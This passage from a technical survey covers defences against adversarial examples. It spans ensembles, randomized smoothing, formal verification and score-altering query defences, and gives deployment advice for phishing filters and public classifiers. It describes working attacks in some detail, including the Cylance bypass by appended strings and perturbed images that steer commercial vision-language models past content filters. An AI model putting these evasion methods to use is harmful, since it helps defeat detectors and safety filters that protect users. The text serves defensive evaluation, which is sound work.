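Seven of the nine defences raised accuracy by less than 25 percentage points over an undefended network, whichever method the attacker used to make the examples. Pang and colleagues' ensemble did slightly worse than no defence on CIFAR-10. Output codes also did worse, except when the attacker had only 1% of the training images. These ensembles therefore also failed against attackers without full access.

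BUZz did much better. It applies a different secret transformation to the image for each network and rejects the input unless all the networks agree. With eight networks, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 66.7 points under the attack that worked best on the undefended network. Rejection also makes it harder for the attacker to train a substitute model, because a rejected image has no label to learn from.

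BUZz's clean accuracy was about 17 points lower than an undefended network's, a predictable result of requiring unanimity. If eight networks were each right 95% of the time with independent errors, all eight would be right on only 66% of clean images. The test also kept the transformations secret, so it doesn't show how well BUZz would work if they leaked.

### Choosing a network at random

MTDeep applies "moving target defence", a strategy from computer security in which the defender keeps switching between systems. Sengupta and colleagues choose one network at random for each image and use a Stackelberg game to set the probability of choosing each network. The attacker can learn these probabilities but not which network is chosen for a given image.

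The MNIST experiments used a convolutional network, a simple fully connected network and a recurrent network, which processes its input as a sequence. The table gives each network's accuracy under FGSM attacks crafted against each of the three.

| Network chosen | Attack made for convolutional | Attack made for fully connected | Attack made for recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 11.6% | 47.5% | 74.7% |
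| Fully connected | 36.4% | 2.0% | 38.1% |
| Recurrent | 35.7% | 24.1% | 9.7% |

A defender who always uses the convolutional network gets 11.6% accuracy in the worst case, and the other two networks do worse. Choosing among the three with equal probability guarantees 24.5%. If the defender cares only about attacked images, the best mix is about 27% convolutional, 6% fully connected and 67% recurrent, which guarantees 29.2%. The full game also counts accuracy on clean images. Sengupta and colleagues warn that choosing with equal probability can be worse than using one network, because it uses weak networks as often as strong ones.

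Random selection works best if each attack affects only one network. Sengupta and colleagues call this property "differential immunity". Their measure of it simplifies to

$$\delta = 1 - \max_u \frac{a_u}{b_u + 1}$$

Here $b_u$ is the percentage of images on which attack $u$ fools the network most vulnerable to it, and $a_u$ is the percentage for the least vulnerable network. The measure ranges from nearly 0, when some strong attack fools every network equally, to 1. It is 0.29 for the MNIST networks because the attack made for the convolutional network also fools the other two about 64% of the time.

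The 29.2% guarantee covers only the attacks in the table, none of which targets all three networks at once. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) objects to a defence that chooses among three to six known models because an attacker may be able to construct one example that misleads all of them.

### Why PGD overrates randomised ensembles

Later work looked more promising because it combined random selection with adversarial training. Pinot and colleagues, who had proved that under certain conditions some randomised classifier beats every deterministic one, trained such ensembles and reported robust accuracy about 15 points higher than a single adversarially trained network's. To account for the randomness, they ran PGD on the exact expected loss, which seems like the right adaptive attack.

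In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed why PGD on the expected loss can fail against randomized ensembles. The gradient of that loss is a weighted sum of the models' gradients, so PGD in effect attacks a blended model that the defender never uses.

Suppose the defender picks one of two linear classifiers with equal probability. The first gets an input wrong if the attacker lowers feature 1 by more than 0.9, and the second if the attacker lowers feature 2 by more than 0.9. The attacker has an $L_2$ budget of 1. PGD on the expected loss lowers both features equally, by 0.71 each, and fools neither classifier. Lowering feature 1 by 1.0 fools the first classifier, which the defender picks half the time. A tester who used only PGD would therefore report 100% accuracy when the true accuracy is 50%.

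In this example, the defender would do better to average the two classifiers, because an attacker would then need a budget of 1.27. Random selection lets the attacker target one model and wait for the defender to choose it.

Training for diversity can increase the measurement error. If two models' gradients point in opposite directions, they can cancel out and leave PGD with no gradient to follow, even though each model is easy to fool.

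Dbouk and Shanbhag built an attack called ARC to avoid this. For linear classifiers, it goes through the models one at a time, starting with the one the defender uses most. For each model, it finds the best direction for fooling that model, adds it to the current perturbation and rescales the result to fit the budget. It keeps the change unless the ensemble's expected accuracy rises. If every model starts out correct and an adversarial example exists within the budget, this version is guaranteed to find one.

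They then tested two-network ensembles on CIFAR-10, using five network designs. Under ARC, the ensembles were less robust than a single adversarially trained network. Pinot and colleagues proved that a better randomised classifier exists, but not that their training method finds it, so this result is consistent with their theorem.

### An ensemble inside one network

*Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (2024), by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, builds an ensemble within a single network. It feeds the network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. This is meant to force an attacker to fool every resolution and layer at once. Perturbations made against the network looked like the target class to a person, which researchers often take as a sign of real robustness.

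The 2024 re-evaluation found that the randomness and the rule for combining predictions had masked the gradient. Standard adaptive attacks then reduced robust accuracy at a perturbation bound of 8/255 far below its initial 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100.

### Stacks of different defences

A defender can also combine several defences for one model, hoping that each stops attacks that the others miss. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three such combinations against a white-box attacker.

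One ensemble was the feature-squeezing detector, which combines colour reduction and smoothing. Another, by Abbasi and Gagné, used a generalist classifier trained on all ten digits and 20 specialists each trained on only some of them. For each digit, one specialist covers the digits it is most often confused with and another covers the rest. The ensemble gives a prediction full confidence only if the generalist and every specialist that covers the predicted digit agree on it.

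The last combination joined three detectors that different teams had designed separately, and rejected an image if any of them raised an alarm. He and colleagues turned evading the detectors and fooling the classifier into a single ordinary attack by adding an "adversarial" class to the classifier. The score of this class is the highest ordinary logit multiplied by one plus the largest detector score, where a positive detector score means an alarm. If the highest logit is 8, the extra class scores 12 and wins when the largest detector score is 0.5, but scores 4 and loses when it is −0.5. An attack that makes the extended classifier choose any other wrong class therefore also gets past all three detectors.

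The table gives the average $L_2$ change needed to fool each system.

| Combination | No defence | Strongest part alone | Whole combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Generalist and specialists, MNIST | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors, CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

On CIFAR-10, the full squeezing detector was easier to beat than colour reduction alone. This is probably partly because the attack on colour reduction ignored the rounding and relied on chance to find images that were still adversarial afterwards. A better attack might have succeeded with a change smaller than 0.95.

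He and colleagues describe the changes as small throughout, which understates them for MNIST, where an $L_2$ change of 4.76 is equivalent to moving every pixel by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. The increase for the specialists may be overstated, because the attack on them aimed at a randomly chosen class, while the figure of 1.38 seems to come from an easier attack that accepted any wrong label.

Adversarial examples often transfer between detectors, which helps explain why the detectors added so little to one another. Examples made to evade the detector of Metzen and colleagues also evaded that of Gong and colleagues 51% of the time and that of Feinman and colleagues 92% of the time. Combining detectors also increases false alarms. Three detectors that each wrongly flag 5% of genuine images could together flag up to 15%.

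*ATHENA* (2020) argues that two or three weak defences are too few, but that a large and varied collection can work. It trains each classifier on images altered in a particular way and combines the classifiers by, for example, a majority vote. This is a reasonable reply to He and colleagues, who tested small collections of components. But the linear example suggests that the benefit would grow slowly even if the classifiers were unrelated, and these are related because they are trained on versions of the same images. The defence should be judged by how well it withstands an attack on the whole collection at once.

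A larger comparison seemed to give stacking some support. In 2019, Ling and colleagues presented DEEPSEC, a testing platform that covered 16 attacks and 13 defences. They found that combining defences did not improve protection overall, but did raise the lower bound of effectiveness.

Carlini criticised the platform in a paper the same year. Its tests used adversarial examples made against undefended models, so the attacker never adapted to the defence. Some attacks and defences had faulty code that made them look weaker than they were. The platform also scored each defence by its average result over many attacks, although a real attacker would choose the most effective one. Even the improved lower bound therefore applies only to attackers who don't know about the defences. He and colleagues had already shown that a stack of defences gives much less protection against an attacker who knows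 about them.

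## Choosing and combining defences for a deployed system

Most published tests of these defences assume an attacker who follows a gradient and keeps the change to the input small. Real attackers often do neither, so a team choosing a defence should first work out which attacks its system is likely to face.

### What attackers do in practice

NIST cites a study of a phishing detector that combines several models and passes doubtful pages to human analysts. Of 4,600 doubtful pages, 100 were found to be adversarial, all made with simple image edits. The paper itself, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), gives a higher count of about 9,000 doubtful samples for July 2022, most of them unlike anything in the training data. The team also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that involved gradients.

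This evidence is incomplete because the study examined only pages the detector was unsure about. A good gradient attack would make the detector confidently wrong, so the page would never reach an analyst. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they can't prove real attackers never compute gradients.

Attackers have used equally simple methods against face recognition. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, using masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of other people. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man later got fake driving licences past the service by wearing wigs, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

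Researchers evaded a commercial malware detector with a similarly crude edit. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the firm appended text strings from the video game Rocket League to malicious programs. Cylance's neural network treated the strings as strong evidence that a program was harmless. According to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution*, the product missed almost 90% of 384 altered programs. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) puts the bypass's success rate at about 85%, and at 50% in Cylance's own tests. Skylight's researchers had to study the model to find the strings, but after that anyone could reuse them.

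Cylance's detector was an ensemble, but that didn't prevent evasion. The company responded by adding checks for tampering, limiting how much certain features could affect the score, and removing the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still evade the detector by manipulating the remaining features, and advised combining machine learning with signatures, rules and checks elsewhere on the network.

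None of these attackers had to keep the change small in any norm. A phishing page only has to keep fooling people, and Yuan, Hao and colleagues found in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* that users notice typos but tend to overlook much larger visual changes. The size of a change in pixels is therefore a poor guide to whether users will notice it, and a classifier that resists changes of 8/255 may still miss a phishing page with a cropped logo.

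Small perturbations still matter in some systems. *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* describes adversarial phishing pages that completely bypassed the image classifier in Google Chrome and still looked right to a person. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary PGD on several public CLIP models, which match images with text, and sent the perturbed images to commercial models that answer questions about pictures. The attacks, which tried to make the models misidentify people or to evade content filters, succeeded 22% to 100% of the time across six models. A small norm suits this threat because the user sees the same picture as the model and must not notice the change.

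### The defences that NIST considers resilient

Vassilev and colleagues conclude that three classes of defence have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. They don't regard the problem as solved, since all three reduce accuracy or require extra computation. Randomised smoothing and formal verification are not among the five families in the surveys. Both can certify a prediction, which means proving that no change to the input up to a given size would alter it.

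### Randomised smoothing

A smoothed classifier gives the label that an ordinary network would choose most often if the input had random noise on it. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, so that it learns to classify noisy images.
2. Make many noisy copies of each new input and classify them all.
3. Return the most common label, or decline to answer if the vote is too close.
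4. Use the vote to estimate the probability of the top class, $p_A$, and of the runner-up, $p_B$, and calculate the certified radius.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change with an $L_2$ size below this radius can alter the label:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Suppose the noise level is 0.5, the top class has probability 0.9 and the runner-up has 0.1. The two values of $\Phi^{-1}$ are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

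The proof works because an attacker who moves the image also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it. If the move is short compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and the vote can't change much whatever the network does. In the example, a move of 0.64 is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise. At worst, that lowers the top class's share of the vote from 0.9 to 0.5, where the runner-up could tie with it. The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker searches, so a cleverer attack can't break it.

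The extra computation when the system runs comes from the noisy copies, because each one needs its own pass through the network. The defender estimates the probabilities from these copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. If the defender accepts a 0.1% chance, the noise is 0.5, and every copy gets the same label, then 100 copies certify a radius of 0.75, 1,000 copies certify 1.23, and 100,000 copies certify 1.91.

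Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet against $L_2$ changes below 0.5. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image, a change of 0.5 moves each value by only about a third of a step on the 0–255 scale. The usual $L_\infty$ budget for ImageNet allows four steps per value, which can add up to an $L_2$ change of about 6. Adding more noise can increase the certified radius, but it also hides detail and lowers clean accuracy.

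Smoothing with Gaussian noise that has the same spread in every direction certifies robustness only to $L_2$ changes. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other kinds of noise that cover differently shaped sets of changes, along with several negative results about smoothing. It also reports that adding adversarial training to smoothing produced larger certified radii. A team that doesn't want to retrain its classifier can put a diffusion model in front of it to remove the noise from each copy, as Vassilev and colleagues also mention.

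A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the radius within which the wrong label is certified. An attacker who exceeds the assumed budget can therefore produce an input with a wrong label and a valid certificate.

### Formal verification

Formal verification works through a network's layers to prove a statement about its output. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical task, in which the verifier is given a digit classifier, one image, a perturbation budget and a time limit. The verifier proves that no allowed change to the image alters the label, finds a change that does, or reaches no answer in time.

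Many verifiers calculate a range for each value in the network. Suppose an attacker can set a pixel $x$ anywhere from 0 to 1, and the correct class leads by

$$m = \max(0,\,x) - \max(0,\,x-0.5) + 0.3$$

The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so the lead is at least 0 − 0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2. This bound is too low to prove that the label is safe, but only because it combines the lowest first term with the highest second term, which can't occur at the same $x$.

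The verifier can then split the range at 0.5. Below 0.5, the second term is zero, so the lead is at least 0.3. Above 0.5, the first term is at least 0.5 and the second at most 0.5, so the lead is again at least 0.3. The label is therefore safe for every value of $x$. This method is called branch and bound. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, combines a more refined version with fast calculation on graphics processors. However, a large network may need an enormous number of splits.

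The competition allows up to six hours for each set of tasks, which could be 100 images at 3.6 minutes each. At that rate, one machine could check 400 images a day. The tasks now include classifiers that distinguish 100 or more kinds of object, but Ladner and colleagues still call verification an open problem. Vassilev and colleagues note that verifiers support only certain operations inside a network.

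Each proof covers one image and one perturbation budget, so a new input needs a new proof. Verification therefore suits small networks and audits before release better than busy services. Many verifiers also model exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its numbers, so the two can disagree very close to the decision boundary.

### Defences against attackers who send queries

An attacker without the weights may need hundreds of queries to find an adversarial example. Rate limits slow the search. At 100 queries a day per account, an attack that needs 1,000 queries takes ten days from one account, or one day from ten accounts. The operator can also monitor for long runs of nearly identical inputs, which ordinary users rarely send.

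These measures force attackers to use fewer queries, but some attackers need very few. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, in which the winning team used 320 queries and relied only on its knowledge of phishing. An attacker who transfers examples from a public model, as Zhang and colleagues did, may need no test queries.

A service can also alter the scores it returns without changing the label. One such defence, AAA, makes the margin between the top score and the runner-up's appear to rise when it falls. In one version, if the true margin is between 0 and 6, the attacker sees 6 minus that margin. Lowering the true margin from 5 to 4 raises the visible one from 1 to 2, so an attacker who looks for lower margins rejects a useful change.

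In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) beat AAA with an attack that switches between lowering and raising the visible margin whenever progress stops. Their defence, DLD, makes the visible margin jump between two lines, one that rises as the true margin rises and one that falls. The attacker can't tell which line a given score comes from.

The defences were tested with Square Attack, allowing 2,500 queries per image and an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.05. The table gives one ImageNet network's accuracy on images that it originally classified correctly.

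| Defence | Ordinary attack | Attack that switches direction | Attack that sometimes accepts worse steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 6.9% | 61.5% |
| AAA, simple version | 79.9% | 17.5% | 68.5% |
| AAA, wave version | 61.7% | 41.5% | 62.6% |
| DLD | 76.4% | 77.7% | 66.3% |

A better adaptive attack might reduce DLD's accuracy well below the 66.3% that Fu and colleagues treat as its worst case. The attack that produced this figure is weak, since it leaves even the undefended network with 61.5% accuracy.

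Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, change the returned probabilities so that the gradient an attacker estimates from them is misleading. The defence leaves every predicted label unchanged and adds about 15% to prediction time. It also shifts the probabilities about twice as far as AAA does, which matters to customers who rely on them. On an ImageNet transformer, it reduced the success rate of Square Attack under $L_\infty$ from 97.9% to 33.8%.

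The better of two adaptive attacks succeeded 30.1% of the time, slightly less often than the ordinary attack. If both attacks had the same budget, this would suggest that the adaptive test was weak.

Neither defence moves the decision boundary, so the adversarial examples remain. Fu and colleagues say that DLD makes no difference against an attacker who ignores the scores and uses only the labels. Altering the scores therefore can't protect a model better than withholding them would. A service that doesn't need to return scores should return only labels, since it loses nothing by doing so.

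### A procedure for choosing

Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most real applications may have no immediate need for an adversarially robust model, because other design choices can remove the risk. This is a sensible starting point, and it leads to the following order of work:

1. **Write down the cheapest attack that would succeed.** Include edits that need no machine learning, and estimate what a successful attack would cost the defender.
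2. **Find out what the attacker can get.** If the attacker can obtain the weights, limits on queries and changes to the scores are useless.
3. **Change the system around the model.** Add evidence that is costly to fake, send doubtful cases to people, and return as little information as possible.
4. **Decide whether small perturbations are still a serious threat.** If they are, use adversarial training with a budget taken from the threat model. If the application needs a proof, consider smoothing or verification.
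5. **Attack the whole system.** Use both simple edits and adaptive attacks, and repeat the test when the system or its attackers change.

Facebook's spam system, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, is an example of the third step. Its early layers block attacks that depend on volume, including repeated queries. Every layer combines machine learning with other methods, and the system applies deep learning mainly to the few events that reach the last layer. The system also delays its response, which makes it harder for a spammer to learn which change worked. These layers differ from a stack of weak defences around one classifier because a change to the message doesn't necessarily get past a check on the sender's behaviour.

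The table compares the options. "Ordinary" refers to an undefended model of the same kind.

| Option | Attacker it assumes | Effect on clean accuracy | Training cost | Running cost | Standing under adaptive tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game-based design | Pays for each change, at a cost the defender can estimate | Usually a small loss | Up to 150 times ordinary for one algorithm | Same as ordinary for a single filter | Few tests outside spam |
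| Adversarial training | Has the weights, makes small changes in a known norm | Loss of about 6 to 21 points on standard image sets | About 9 times ordinary | Same as ordinary | Has held up, but leaves many errors |
| Defensive distillation | Follows the gradient of the final probabilities | Almost none | About twice ordinary | Same as ordinary | Broken |
| PCA and feature squeezing | Doesn't know about the defence | Usually a small loss | Low | Low | Little protection |
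| Diffusion purification | Can't calculate the exact gradient | Some loss | High if no diffusion model is available | Often 100 or more extra passes | Well below the original claims |
| Ensembles | Attacks one model or relies on transfer | Varies | One run per model | One pass per model, or one in total with random selection | Weak without adversarial training |
| Randomised smoothing | Stays within an $L_2$ radius | Loss that grows with the noise | About ordinary | Often 100 to 100,000 passes | Proof holds within the radius |
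| Formal verification | Stays within a stated budget | None from the check itself | None for the check itself | Often minutes per input, usually before release | Proof holds for each input checked |
| Rate limits and query monitoring | Needs many queries | None | None | Low | Transfer avoids them |
| Altered scores | Needs accurate scores | None | None | Up to about 15% more | AAA broken, newer versions lack outside tests |

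Brink, van Stijn and colleagues warn in *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems* that defences added during operation must not overload the existing system. For a busy service, a defence's entry in the running-cost column may therefore rule it out, however robust it is.

### A phishing filter

A phisher can make many pages cheaply and needs only some of them to get past the classifier. The edits made to evade detection can be large, as long as victims still trust the page. Adversarial training against small $L_\infty$ changes is therefore a low priority. The money is better spent on checking evidence that stays the same when the phisher blurs a bank's logo, such as the page's web address, the age of its domain and the account that sent the link.

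The team should train the image model on cropped, masked and blurred pages, including real ones that analysts have found. At the rate in NIST's figures, analysts would look at 46 doubtful pages for each adversarial one, so the team has to consider the analysts' workload when setting the threshold for review. They should also check a sample of the pages that the model passed with high confidence, since reviewing only doubtful pages would miss attacks that the model confidently misclassified.

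The filter shouldn't return scores, and it should limit repeated submissions of similar pages. If the image model runs in the user's browser, the attacker can copy it and test pages offline. This makes it more important to have a second check on the company's own servers that uses different evidence.

For the final test, the team could give a phishing expert about 1,000 queries and count how many pages get past the filter. The contest winner needed 320 queries, so a test with 1,000 is realistic. It should include tricks that exploit parts of the system outside the classifier, such as a page that displays its logo only after the filter has taken a screenshot.

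### A downloadable image classifier

Anyone who downloads a classifier has its weights and can attack it offline for as long as they like. Rate limits and query monitoring don't apply, and an attacker can remove any code that alters the scores and discover any secret transformations. The publisher can't recall old copies when someone finds a weakness, so a defence that depends on quick repairs is unsuitable.

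Adversarial training is the main option because it builds the protection into the weights and adds no computation at inference. The publisher should report clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack at a stated perturbation budget, and results for other norms and for patches. Many users will never face an attacker and would lose clean accuracy for no benefit, so publishing an ordinary version alongside the robust one lets each user choose.

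A version trained on noisy images would let users add randomised smoothing themselves. Running the network 1,000 times per image is practical for someone checking a few valuable images a day, but not for a phone app that labels live video. Verification is realistic only if the network is small enough, in which case the publisher can report the share of test images proved robust.

Publishing the weights also creates a risk for related systems, since Zhang and colleagues began their attacks on commercial models with public ones. A company that offers both a downloadable model and a hosted service should therefore test the service with adversarial examples made on the downloadable model, especially if both use the same underlying network.
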